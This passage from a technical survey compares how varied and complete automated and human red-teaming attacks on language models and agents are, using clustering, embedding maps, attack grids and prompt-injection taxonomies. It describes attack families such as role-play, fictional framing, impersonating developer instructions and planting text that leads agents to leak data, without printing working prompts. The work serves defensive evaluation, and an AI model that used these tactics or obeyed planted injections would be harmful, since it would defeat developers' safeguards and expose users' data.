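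Because the formula depends on group size, Ward clustering can merge two rare and very different attack methods before two common and nearly identical ones. For two groups of 100 attacks whose centres are 0.2 apart, the formula gives 50 × 0.04 = 2.0. For two groups of five whose centres are 0.8 apart, it gives 2.5 × 0.64 = 1.6, so the smaller groups are merged first.

### Clusters in automated attacks

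Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, ran HDBSCAN on the results of a system that chooses its strategies from a library. The library comes from WildTeaming, an earlier project that collected 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from the internet and paired them at random. The new system instead draws 500 random pairs on each trial, and a small neural network predicts how well each would work, with extra randomness where it has little data. The attacker turns the best-scoring pair into a message, a judge model (Llama Guard 2) checks the reply, and the network learns from the result. The system never reuses a pair that has succeeded.

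The network acts as a planner, though it picks strategies instead of writing them. The team ran it in a "subtle" setting, which favours exploration, and an "aggressive" one, which favours whatever has worked so far. The table compares both settings with random pairing, using 10,000 trials each against Llama-3-70B. The similarity scores are average cosines, so lower values mean more variety.

| | Random pairs | Subtle | Aggressive |
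|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Similarity between successful requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Similarity between successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |
| Topic clusters | not reported | 14 | 24 |

The minimum cluster size and minimum samples setting were both 15, and the distance threshold was 0.25. The aggressive attacker produced ten more topic clusters than the subtle one, but its requests were less varied by every measure. It used fewer different requests, and they were more alike. Cluster counts alone can therefore mislead a developer about which attacker's requests were more varied.

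Zymet and colleagues attribute the extra clusters to the larger number of successes. They describe the 24 clusters as finer-grained than the 14, with about the same range of harm categories but more weight on medical and health themes. Their explanation works only if the analysis counted a request every time it succeeded, because the aggressive setting had fewer different requests to cluster. Each request in that setting succeeded 4.3 times on average, so four similar requests would often be enough to form a cluster of 15.

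Against another target, Mistral-7B, successful requests became more alike during the run in the aggressive setting. Their average similarity rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 at the end, while in the subtle setting it stayed near 0.15. Giving the attacker three tactics per request instead of one kept the requests more varied but produced fewer successes. Against Llama-3.3-70B, an aggressive run with three tactics had 3,711 successes from 2,725 different requests, compared with 5,579 successes from 1,900 requests with one tactic.

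Some of the concentration seems to reflect weaknesses that the target models share. A network trained aggressively on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B without retraining, compared with 8.8% for random pairs and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself.

#### Topics and tactics

The team also clustered the tactics from the subtle run and found nine families. The four largest were fictitious framing (30.8%), role-playing (26.7%), obfuscation (22.3%) and legitimisation (9.3%), together 89% of the total. Even if the other five families shared the remaining 11% equally, the nine would be only about as varied as five families of equal size, by the same entropy calculation as in the Vendi score. Most of the 1,414 different tactics in the table must therefore be variations on a few ideas.

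Clustering the requests and the tactics separately is a good design. Most sets of attacks mix the subject and the method in one text, and the researcher needs something like goal masking to separate them. Here the system built each attack from a request and a tactic, so the analysis can treat the 14 request clusters as subjects and the nine tactic clusters as methods.

These clusters group tactics, and the attacker may follow its tactic loosely or not at all when it writes the final message, so nine families of tactics don't guarantee nine kinds of message. The families also can't include any method missing from the library. Zymet and colleagues note that they found much the same topics and tactic types as WildTeaming had, as we would expect, since their system draws on WildTeaming's collection.

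The shares are also hard to interpret without knowing what the library contains. If 30% of the 13,311 tactics use fictitious framing, a 30.8% share of the successes would mean that such framing works no better than the average tactic. Clustering the successes from random pairing with the same settings would provide a baseline.

#### A map of test cases

Plotting embeddings of test cases together is another way to compare automated attackers with people. Zhou and colleagues did this for AutoRedTeamer, the system that gathers attack methods from published research. They plotted its successful test cases alongside those from PAIR and from AIR-Bench, a benchmark that people curated to cover risk categories named in regulation. The plot covers three risk categories chosen at random. PAIR started from the same initial test messages as AutoRedTeamer, a sensible control that keeps the two systems'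 subjects similar.

The team concluded that AutoRedTeamer's cases spread more widely than PAIR's and lie closer to the human-curated ones. They judged this by eye from a plot and gave no distances or cluster counts for it, so the plot can't support the paper's stronger claim that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated benchmarks. They could easily have added mean distances and Vendi scores for equal-sized samples from the three sets.

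The plot also shows little of the variety in AutoRedTeamer's full attack library. For tests that start from a risk category, AutoRedTeamer excludes attacks that change the meaning of the text, such as encodings, so that the finished cases can be reused as starting prompts. The spread on the plot therefore comes largely from the scenarios the system writes and the milder rewriting methods.

#### Grouping by what the attack adds

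Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, tried to group attacks by method directly. Their system, JailExpert, stores successful attacks and reuses them on new goals. The team filled the store with successes from four earlier methods on the JailbreakBench test set, between 163 and 328 for each of seven target models. To group them, they embedded both the full attack prompt and the plain request inside it, and subtracted:

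drift = embedding of the full prompt − embedding of the plain request

JailExpert's way of grouping attacks came from research on models' internal activations, which found that the difference between the activations for a jailbreak and for the plain request helps to tell attack strategies apart. Activations are only available for open models, so JailExpert uses ordinary text embeddings instead. It then picks the pattern with the best record from each group and applies it to the new goal.

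The team used the silhouette score to judge the groupings. For each attack, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The attack's score is

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

An attack that is 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the next one scores 0.6. The average over all attacks is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap. A high average doesn't show that the groups correspond to attack methods, because a set that splits cleanly by subject would also score well.

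Subtracting the request has the same weakness as Deng and colleagues' seed distance. If an attacker hides every request in the same three-page letter, and the letter's embedding hardly changes with the request, then two drifts differ only because the requests are about different subjects.

Wang and colleagues' plot shows distinct groups, which they take to reflect core differences between jailbreak methods. This is encouraging, but the attacks came from four systems, each with its own templates and ways of rewriting a request, so attacks from one system may cluster because they share a style. A harder test would be to group attacks from a single attacker that writes each message from scratch.

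### Clusters in attacks written by people

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that human red teamers also repeat themselves, drifting towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit when their instructions are open-ended. In their study at Google DeepMind, 225 people acted as attackers in 8,360 conversations with a company model. A program did part of a planner's job by giving each person instructions that combined a rule to break, a level of hostility, a type of use and, for some rules, a demographic group for the model to insult or stereotype.

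The team compared these dialogues with red-teaming dialogues from Anthropic and from an event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. They limited each set to 4,000 dialogues, embedded them, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP using five neighbours, and applied Ward clustering to all four sets together. They fixed the number of clusters at 20 beforehand so that people could inspect them all. Two reviewers named the clusters independently, and a third helped settle the two they disagreed on.

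The team chose the total of 20 clusters, so that number doesn't measure variety. The spread of each set over the clusters is more useful. The table gives two summaries of this spread, calculated from the published counts. The effective number is calculated like the Vendi score, but with cluster shares in place of eigenvalues.

| Set | Dialogues | Share in its three largest clusters | Effective number of clusters |
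|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 52% | 10.7 |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 43% | 12.7 |
| STAR | 3,976 | 56% | 9.8 |
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | 55% | 11.4 |

The paper's text describes STAR as less clustered than the other red-teaming sets, but a figure caption calls the clustering similar. The counts fit the caption better, and if anything STAR's dialogues are slightly more concentrated. Their three largest clusters are about gender and race bias, racism, and medical topics, and the instructions targeted these areas. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that structured instructions give more control over the area tested without making the attacks more repetitive, and the counts are roughly consistent with that.

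Nearly all of the clusters are topics, such as politics, drugs, mathematics or medical advice. Two have labels that describe the target's behaviour, "Refusal, AI Training" and "Punting/Unable To Respond", because the team embedded whole dialogues, including the model's replies. None of the 20 labels is a clear attack method like role-playing, so the analysis shows the topics of the attacks but not the methods.

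The clusters also show that Ward's formula tends to split large themes and combine small ones. Three clusters deal with prejudice (gender and race bias, demographic hate, and racism), while a single smaller cluster combines account passwords with stories.

Of the flagged conversations, 44% fall into two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about images and software. Only 100 of the 11,626 dialogues (0.9%) in the three red-teaming sets fall into them. Part of the gap is due to how the sets were collected, since STAR's red teamers couldn't upload files and users may flag an answer because it is wrong or unhelpful. But the gap still suggests that three large human red-teaming efforts paid little attention to areas where users reported problems. The team could see this only because it included data from outside red teaming.

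#### A public competition against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger collection of human attacks. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed to attack 22 models that acted as agents in 44 simulated settings. About 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts made an agent break its rules. Gray Swan AI ran the competition on its own platform, and the UK AI Security Institute helped judge it.

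The researchers embedded the successful attacks and plotted them with UMAP. Among attacks that made an agent buy something it shouldn't, they found smaller groups that "roughly correspond to broader attack strategies". They clustered with DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN. The user sets one fixed radius for the whole map, and a cluster grows wherever enough attacks lie within that radius of one another, so a larger radius generally gives fewer clusters.

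Clustering the attacks on a single behaviour holds the subject constant, so the clusters are more likely to reflect method. The common strategies listed in the paper include imitating the developer's instructions, imitating the model's own reasoning and pretending that a new session has begun. The clusters match these strategies only approximately, and the match holds for a single behaviour, so it doesn't give the total number of strategies in the competition.

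The team also looked for attacks that work on many goals. They embedded the successful single-message attacks and linked two of them only if their goals differed and their cosine similarity was above 0.9. Each chain of linked attacks formed a cluster. Because a shared subject can't create a link under this rule, linked attacks probably share a template. The paper plots clusters that cover at least five behaviours and two models. One attack text, with only the request swapped, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Grouping by subject would make those successes look like dozens of different attacks.

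Chains can join attacks that are not very similar. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62. The researchers guarded against this by plotting only clusters with an average internal similarity above 0.9.

The prizes probably encouraged people to reuse templates. The competition paid out $171,800, partly for the total number of successful attacks and partly for speed, and the quickest way to collect many successes is to apply a working template to the next scenario. Other prizes went to the first person to break a model. The clusters therefore reflect the prize rules as well as the agents' weaknesses.

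#### Labelling by hand

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks by method without clustering. In their challenge, 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. The researchers labelled all 1,364 dialogues by hand, using a taxonomy with seven families of technique.

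Impersonation or fiction appeared in 696 dialogues (51.0%), attempts to give the model conflicting goals in 624, attempts to overload its attention in 289, persuasion in 250, gradual corruption of the conversation in 198, encoding in 139 and false claims of privilege in 100. These add up to 2,296 labels, or about 1.7 per dialogue, because most attacks combined several techniques.

A clustering algorithm like those above puts each attack in at most one cluster. A dialogue in which someone plays a character, invents an emergency and switches to a code would therefore be counted under only one of those techniques. Hand labeling avoids this, but only for techniques already in the taxonomy.

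Only 185 of the dialogues succeeded, so the success rates are rough. Of the seven families, gradual corruption had the highest rate, at 17.2%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The rate was 15.1% for impersonation and fiction, and 6.4% for dialogues with no recognisable technique.

#### People and automated attackers

These studies allow one rough comparison between people and an automated attacker. Impersonation or fiction appeared in 105 (57%) of the students' 185 successful dialogues. In Zymet and colleagues' subtle run, fictitious framing and role-playing together made up 57.5% of the clustered tactics.

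The close match is partly luck, since the targets, languages and counting rules all differ. It is also partly to be expected, because the automated system took its tactics from a collection that people had written. The match suggests that a system which recombines human tactics ends up favouring much the same ones as people do. X-Teaming's planner writes its own strategies, so clustering its plans by method alongside human attacks on the same target would be a better test of whether automated attackers find different methods from people.

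Zhou and colleagues make a more direct comparison by putting human-curated and automated test cases on one map, but they give no numbers. The human results also don't represent everything people can do, since students with two hours, paid red teamers with written instructions, and people competing for prizes produced quite different collections of attacks.

### From clusters to coverage

An attacker with more clusters has not necessarily covered more of a target's weaknesses. Suppose two attackers test the umbrella shop's assistant, and a researcher runs HDBSCAN on each one's successful attacks with a minimum cluster size of 15. Attacker A tries to extract six kinds of information, such as the discount code, the staff rota and the supplier's prices, using the same two methods for each. Attacker B tries to extract only the discount code but uses nine methods. If every combination of information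 and method forms its own cluster, A has 12 clusters and B has nine, even though B found more methods that work.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 6 | 1 |
| Methods | 2 | 9 |
| Successful attacks | 360 (30 for each subject and method) | 240 (34 for each of six methods, 12 for each of three) |
| Clusters | 12 | 6 |
| Attacks counted as noise | 0 | 36 |
| Clusters after perfect goal masking | 2 | 6 |

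Attacker A has twice as many clusters as attacker B, but two repairs would stop all 360 of A's attacks, while B found nine methods that require repairs. Goal masking puts B ahead, though it still misses three of B's methods because each has only 12 successes. Lowering the minimum cluster size to 10 would recover them. A's result is more useful if the shop mainly worries about how many kinds of information can leak, so a cluster count means little until the researcher decides what it should measure.

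#### Strategies that no one tried

Clustering only groups the attacks in the data, so it can't reveal a strategy that neither attacker tried. Suppose the assistant gives the discount code to anyone who writes in Welsh, and neither attacker ever does. No choice of algorithm or settings will produce a Welsh cluster. If the researcher clusters only the successful attacks, the clusters will also miss any method that worked but that the judge failed to recognise.

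Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next attack uses a new method is roughly the share of attacks so far whose method has appeared exactly once. Every method in B's results appears at least 12 times, so the estimate is zero. That is a reasonable forecast of B's next attack, but a different attacker could still find the Welsh weakness. HDBSCAN also tends to label rare methods as noise, which removes the evidence the estimate needs.

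#### More successes, more clusters

An attacker can produce more clusters just by succeeding more often. Against Llama-3-70B, the subtle run had 1,552 successes and the aggressive run had 4,500. With a minimum cluster size of 15, a theme must make up at least 0.97% of the successes to form a cluster in the subtle run, but only 0.33% in the aggressive run.

Suppose an attacker's successes always fall into the same 40 themes, with the second theme half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. We would expect 24 themes to reach 15 attacks in a sample of 1,552 successes, and all 40 to do so in a sample of 4,500. The larger sample would produce 16 more clusters even though the attacker is no more varied.

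Real clusters also depend on how densely the attacks are packed, so this calculation doesn't explain why the two runs produced 14 and 24 clusters. But it does show that the counts could differ even if the attacks were equally varied. A fairer comparison would draw 1,552 attacks at random from the 4,500, cluster them, and repeat this many times. Weidinger and colleagues similarly cut their data sets to similar sizes.

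#### Distances on a flat map

Maps of embeddings are even easier to over-interpret than cluster counts. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, and ten equidistant points need nine dimensions. If ten unrelated attack strategies are all equally far apart, a two-dimensional map must therefore draw some closer together than others.

UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, so an island on the map is often a real group. An island's size and its distance from the next one are much less reliable, and both can change with the number of neighbours or a new random start. Weidinger and colleagues point out that UMAP assumes the data are spread evenly over an underlying surface. That is unlikely in red teaming, because people return to strategies that work.

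These distortions affect the three maps differently. STAR clustered the points on the two-dimensional map itself, so some of its 20 clusters may be products of the flattening. The competition's map is safer, because the team used it to look for groups within one behaviour and then checked roughly what those groups were. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that AutoRedTeamer's cases spread more widely than PAIR's depends on how much area the points cover, which a flat map preserves badly. Clustering the original embeddings, or a version reduced to ten dimensions, and using the flat map only as an illustration would avoid most of the problem.

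#### Checking clusters against methods

The most direct check is to label a sample of attacks by method and compare the labels with the clusters. If a cluster contains several methods, the clustering is too coarse or has grouped attacks by subject. Clustering can also split one method across several clusters, which shows up only when the clusters are compared with each other. For example, each of attacker A's 12 clusters contains exactly one method, but there are only two methods across all 12.

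Hand labelling is slow, but language models may not be accurate enough to replace it. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in 91 of their successful dialogues, without showing it the target's final reply. It found 22% of the technique families that the human labellers marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. A newer model might do better, but a team that uses a model to label its clusters by method should first test it on a few hundred attacks that people have labelled.

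## Counting which techniques and attack paths have been covered

If a red team finds nine clusters of attacks on the umbrella shop's assistant, nobody can tell whether there were ten to find or a hundred. Writing a list of techniques before the test solves part of this problem, because the team can count how many items on the list led to a successful attack. Coverage is that count as a share of the list:

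coverage = listed items with at least one successful attack ÷ all listed items

Suppose the shop's developers list 20 ways of getting the assistant to reveal something it should withhold, and the attacker succeeds with 13 of them. Coverage is 65%. The developers can also see which seven are left and check whether the attacker tried them. If "write in another language" is on the list, the attacker will have to try it, and may find the weakness to Welsh that both attackers missed in the clustering example.

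Untried items matter because an assistant is only as robust as its weakest point. *AutoPI* expresses this as an inequality. If R(*c*) is the share of scenarios in which a target withstands the best attacks of class *c*, then

lowest R(*c*) among the classes tested ≥ lowest R(*c*) among all classes

Suppose the shop's assistant withstands one class of attack in 90% of scenarios, a second in 70% and a third in 20%. A test that includes only the first two will give a worst-case robustness of 70% instead of the true 20%. The paper cites a real case from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker could use only one technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so it evidently left much of it unexplored.

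### Grids of risk category and attack style

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, made this idea popular in red teaming. It adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid. Rainbow Teaming's grid has one axis for the risk category (the kind of harm) and one for the attack style, such as slang or role play. A language model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it to fit another cell. The new prompt replaces the one already in that cell if it does better. RainbowPlus, to which Deng and colleagues added personas, is a later version.

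For the umbrella shop, the rows could be the discount code, the staff rota and the supplier's prices, and the columns could be slang, role play, flattery and a plain request, which makes 12 cells. An attacker that has obtained the discount code through role play would next try role play on the staff rota.

#### Distances do not guarantee a full grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that two prompts can have distant embeddings and still share a style or risk category. Some earlier attackers stored a new prompt only if its embedding was far enough from those of the prompts already stored. According to the paper, this can still fill the store with similar attacks, and the right distance threshold is hard to choose.

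Their own method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles, or 154 cells. The categories come from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The styles are close to Rainbow Teaming's, plus "straightforward request". Each of four attacker models covers a share of the styles and earns a reward when its prompt draws an unsafe reply in its target cell. Llama Guard scores the reply and classifies its risk category, and GPT-4.1 classifies the prompt's style.

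The table shows the share of cells filled, with the QD-score in brackets. A prompt's score is the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the reply is unsafe. The QD-score is the sum of the best prompt's score in each filled cell, and its maximum is 154. GFlowNets is a training method that samples prompts in proportion to their reward, and it uses a store that filters by distance.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
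|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 11% (6.6) | 12% (2.2) | 13% (3.1) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| GFlowNets | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| QDRT | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

The grid keeps the best prompt in each cell even if it scores poorly, so a filled cell in this table may not be a successful attack. Against Gemma, the starting prompts fill about 18 cells with a total score of 2.2, an average of 0.12, so most of them must have drawn safe replies. QDRT's prompts fill about 151 cells with an average of 0.62. Coverage usually counts only cells with a successful attack, and by that measure QDRT's must be lower than 98%, so the QD-score is a better guide. Against Llama, the average score per filled cell is about 0.7 for both QDRT and GFlowNets, so QDRT filled more cells without its attacks being weaker on average.

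The comparison favours QDRT in two ways. Its reward depends on the same grid used to measure the result, while GFlowNets were given no information about the grid. QDRT's attackers also started from prompts that PAIR had already improved, whereas Rainbow Teaming started from the original versions. Much of the gain seems to come from naming the cell. An attacker fine-tuned on example prompts without any reinforcement learning filled 60% to 73% of the grid, and 75% to 83% when each example also named its cell.

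A trained attacker could also learn to write prompts that GPT-4.1 labels as varied when they aren't. To check this, Wang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, label the styles again. QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it still scored higher than GFlowNets on all three targets. This is reassuring, although two language models could make the same mistakes.

#### Grids for agents

An agent's actions matter more than its words, and many styles of request can lead to the same action. *T-MAP* (2026) tested agents that used tools to run code, send messages and email, browse the web and manage files. It sorts attacks into a grid of eight risk categories and eight styles. To fill a cell, one model diagnoses why an attack in another cell succeeded and why the cell's current attack failed. A second model writes a new prompt using this diagnosis and a record of which tool calls have worked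 in sequence. A judge then grades the agent's actions on a scale from refusal to a fully completed harmful action.

T-MAP writes a starting prompt for every cell, so the grid is full from the beginning. It therefore reports the share of cells whose best attack fully achieved its goal, rather than the share of cells filled. It calls this the attack realisation rate, but it is a measure of coverage. Against GPT-5-mini, T-MAP reached 57.8%, or 185 of 320 cells over five sets of tools. A simpler search modelled on Rainbow Teaming reached 32.5%, or 104 cells.

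The team warns that even this figure can exaggerate variety. Suppose the umbrella shop's agent can look up customers, change prices and send emails. An attacker could use slang in one cell and role play in another, but both attacks might lead the agent to look up a customer and then change a price. The team therefore also counted the distinct sequences of tool calls that led to success. T-MAP found 21.8 per set of tools on average, and the search modelled on Rainbow Teaming found 12.8. Some of this gap probably reflects T-MAP's higher success rate, because more successes give more chances to find a new sequence.

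Embedding distances did not reflect most of these differences. The average similarity between prompts was 0.52 for all four simpler methods in the study, although the number of distinct sequences they found ranged from 1.2 to 12.8. The similarity figures cover every prompt left in the grid, successful or not, which may explain part of the mismatch.

### A taxonomy as the attack plan

Lists of eight or eleven styles are short compared with PIATLAS, a taxonomy of prompt injections by Damianakis and Psounis that has 132 entries at its finest level. They classify an injection by how its text is built, regardless of its goal or where the agent reads it. They model the agent's handling of a text as a series of decisions about, for example, where the text came from and whether it contains an instruction. Each class of attack interferes with one decision.

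| What the attacker changes about the text | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly it reads as an instruction | 7 | 26 |
| Where it seems to come from | 5 | 14 |
| How easy it is to read | 8 | 29 |
| The reasons it gives for complying | 7 | 32 |
| The situation or role it sets up | 4 | 13 |
| The form of reply it asks for | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 34 | 132 |

AutoPI, their attacker, uses this list in place of a planner. For each scenario, it first tries a fixed injection from the AgentDojo benchmark. A language model then works through the list, writing one injection for each sub-technique from its definition. If all of these fail, the system writes up to three new versions of each sub-technique's injection, using a judge model's short diagnosis of what went wrong. The new versions must stay within the same sub-technique. The search stops at the first success and makes at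 most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts per scenario.

The researchers also ran AutoPI without the list, so it only rewrote the fixed injection, up to 600 times. They compared both versions with three other attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, here by practising on AgentDojo against the same target. AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections during the attack and needs no training. CtH, which Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Climbing the Hill*, was trained with a reward of 1 for a successful injection and 0 for a failure, with no reward for variety.

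The table shows the results on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The success rate is the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt.

| Attacker | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection | 5 | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, list only | 26 | 54 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, list and then refinement | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refinement of the fixed injection | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
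| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| CtH | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 62.2% on three of four suites |

The success rates compare the methods at roughly equal computing, but the technique counts cover longer runs, in which most of AutoPI's rivals had more attempts. CtH, for example, had 41 attempts per scenario for its success rate and 100 for its technique count. With 100 attempts, its success rate rises to 87.4%. AutoPI therefore had the highest technique count even though most of its rivals used more computing.

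Together, AutoPI and its three rivals succeeded at least once with each of the 34 techniques. AutoPI succeeded with 31, including six that no rival made work, and the rivals succeeded with the other three. So a target may still be vulnerable to a technique that one attacker never made work. AutoPI may have written poor versions of the three it missed, or other techniques may have ended its search before it reached them.

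#### Results with very few successes

The researchers ran 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a better-defended model. Among the adaptive attackers, AutoPI's list and refinement broke six, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run. The fixed injection alone broke four.

According to the paper's abstract, AutoPI's class-level coverage was 25% to 400% higher than that of the other attackers. It covered five of the six classes, compared with four for CtH, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. All four of AutoDojo's successes used the same text. Among scenarios that the fixed injection did not break, AutoPI had two successes and no other attacker had more than one, so one lucky attempt could change the order.

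Having so few successes also limits how much of the full list an attacker can cover. AutoPI's nine techniques out of 34 came from six texts, which could hardly have contained all 34, so the low figure mostly reflects the small number of successes.

### Checks against circularity

AutoPI writes its injections from PIATLAS, and its coverage score also uses PIATLAS, so it could score well just by writing the kinds of injections the score counts.

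To reduce this risk, the researchers labelled every attacker's successful injections after the run, ignoring AutoPI's intended sub-technique. Claude Opus 5.5 read each text in three separate calls, without being told which attacker wrote it, and listed the sub-techniques it found. A label counted if at least two calls agreed on it. Only 73% of the successful injections that AutoPI wrote from the list carried the intended sub-technique, so counting intended sub-techniques would have given a different result.

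The labels still contain errors. On a test set, about 11% of the sub-technique labels from a single call were wrong. Requiring two votes should remove some of these errors, but three calls to one model may repeat the same mistake. Coverage is sensitive to this because one success is enough to count an item as covered. If the labellers wrongly assigned a given technique to one text in 200, a set of 400 successes would have an 87% chance of wrongly getting that label at least once.

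Claude's safety filter also blocked some of the calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's from the count, but at most three from any AutoPI run. PIMiner may therefore have covered one or two more techniques than the table shows.

#### Equal numbers of successes

An attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a rare technique, so the researchers also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's list and refinement covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and CtH 16.5. This reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5.

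Of AutoPI's roughly 400 successes, 98 came from the fixed injection and used the same template. When the researchers left out the scenarios where that injection succeeds and took 132 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.8.

Injections from PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo carry five or six sub-technique labels on average, compared with about two for the injections AutoPI writes from its list. A small sample of their injections therefore covers more techniques. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, eight successful injections from PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, while eight from AutoPI covered 8.8.

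But a label shows only that a technique is present in the text. If an injection containing five techniques works, all five get credit, even if only one made it succeed. A developer who wants to know which weaknesses to repair may learn more from AutoPI's shorter injections, which had a median length of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for CtH.

#### A check without the taxonomy

The researchers also measured variety with embeddings, after masking the goal and any names in each text. They calculated the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score with two encoders. They instructed one encoder to represent the text's persuasive strategy instead of its topic.

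Over all scenarios, with 98 successes each, AutoPI and PIMiner scored about the same with this encoder. Their mean distances were 0.47 and 0.45, and both had a Vendi score of 9.7. With the other encoder, PIMiner scored higher, with a mean distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 13.9, compared with at most 0.50 and 11.8 for AutoPI. When the scenarios that the fixed injection breaks were excluded, AutoPI scored higher on both measures with both encoders.

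Which attacker is more varied therefore depends partly on whether AutoPI's borrowed injection is counted. AutoPI's wider coverage is probably real, since it also appears in the labels and at equal sample sizes. But the embeddings don't support a large gap between AutoPI and PIMiner over the benchmark as a whole.

### Counting vulnerabilities as triples

PIATLAS deliberately leaves out the goal of an attack and the place where the agent reads it. *ASPIRE*, from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, searches over both. Each test in ASPIRE combines a consequence, an injection method and an environment. For the umbrella shop, the consequence might be "the agent sends the discount code to an outsider", the method "disguise the instruction as a routine record", and the environment the shop's calendar.

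Two planners propose the triples. The Explore expert looks for consequences that no test has confirmed and for environments with few tests. The Exploit expert repeats and extends the attacks that have worked. Both consult a graph that records whether each route from planted text to an action has worked, failed or gone untested. A separate component, the realiser, writes the planted text and an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to read it. X-Teaming divides the work in a similar way.

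A test succeeds only if a program confirms that the consequence happened and the agent's record links it to the planted text. Each run has eight rounds, and each expert can make up to eight proposals per round. Each triple with at least one success counts as one vulnerability, and the best attacker found 96.

Without the graph, the system had no successes in these experiments. Replacing the two experts with a single general model, while keeping the graph, lowered the success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 34.7%. These rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's, because they measure the share of tests that worked and because ASPIRE chooses its own consequences and user requests, while AgentDojo's designers fixed those that AutoPI faced.

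The count of 96 is not out of a fixed total, because the experts can invent new consequences as they go. The Explore expert is instructed not to propose a synonym of an existing consequence, but near-duplicates still raise the count.

Coverage of tools and environments can be measured against a complete list. ASPIRE's attacks used all 27 environments and 60 of the 61 tools that an agent uses to read information. The paper's introduction reports this tool figure as "98.4% tools". The attacks used 52 of the 90 tools (58%) that change something, such as by sending an email or making a payment. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, they used 27 of 63 such tools. These lower figures are more informative for a developer because these are the tools that can do damage.

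Even counts out of a known total vary between runs. With a defence called Spotlighting, ASPIRE's attacks used 58 of the 90 tools, six more than without any defence. The researchers suggest that a defence's clear refusals may help the search find better attacks, but the difference could also be chance.

#### The Gini–Simpson index

Coverage ignores how evenly the successes are spread. If 90 of ASPIRE's 96 vulnerabilities used one method and the rest used five others, all six methods would still count as covered. The team therefore also reports the Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that two vulnerabilities picked at random belong to different categories. If *p*ₖ is the share of vulnerabilities in category *k*, then

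Gini–Simpson index = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

Suppose three attackers each find 20 vulnerabilities in the umbrella shop's assistant, using a list of four methods. The first attacker's counts are 14, 4, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. Their squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.535, so the index is 1 − 0.535 = 0.465. The table compares the first attacker with the other two and adds the normalised entropy, which ASPIRE also reports. This is the Shannon entropy of the shares divided by its maximum, ln 4.

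| Vulnerabilities by method | Coverage | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The second attacker ranks slightly ahead of the first on the index but well behind it on coverage and entropy. Squaring brings small shares close to zero, so the two methods that each worked once hardly affect the index. Coverage or entropy is therefore better for a developer who wants to know about rare weaknesses, while the index is more useful for checking whether one method dominates.

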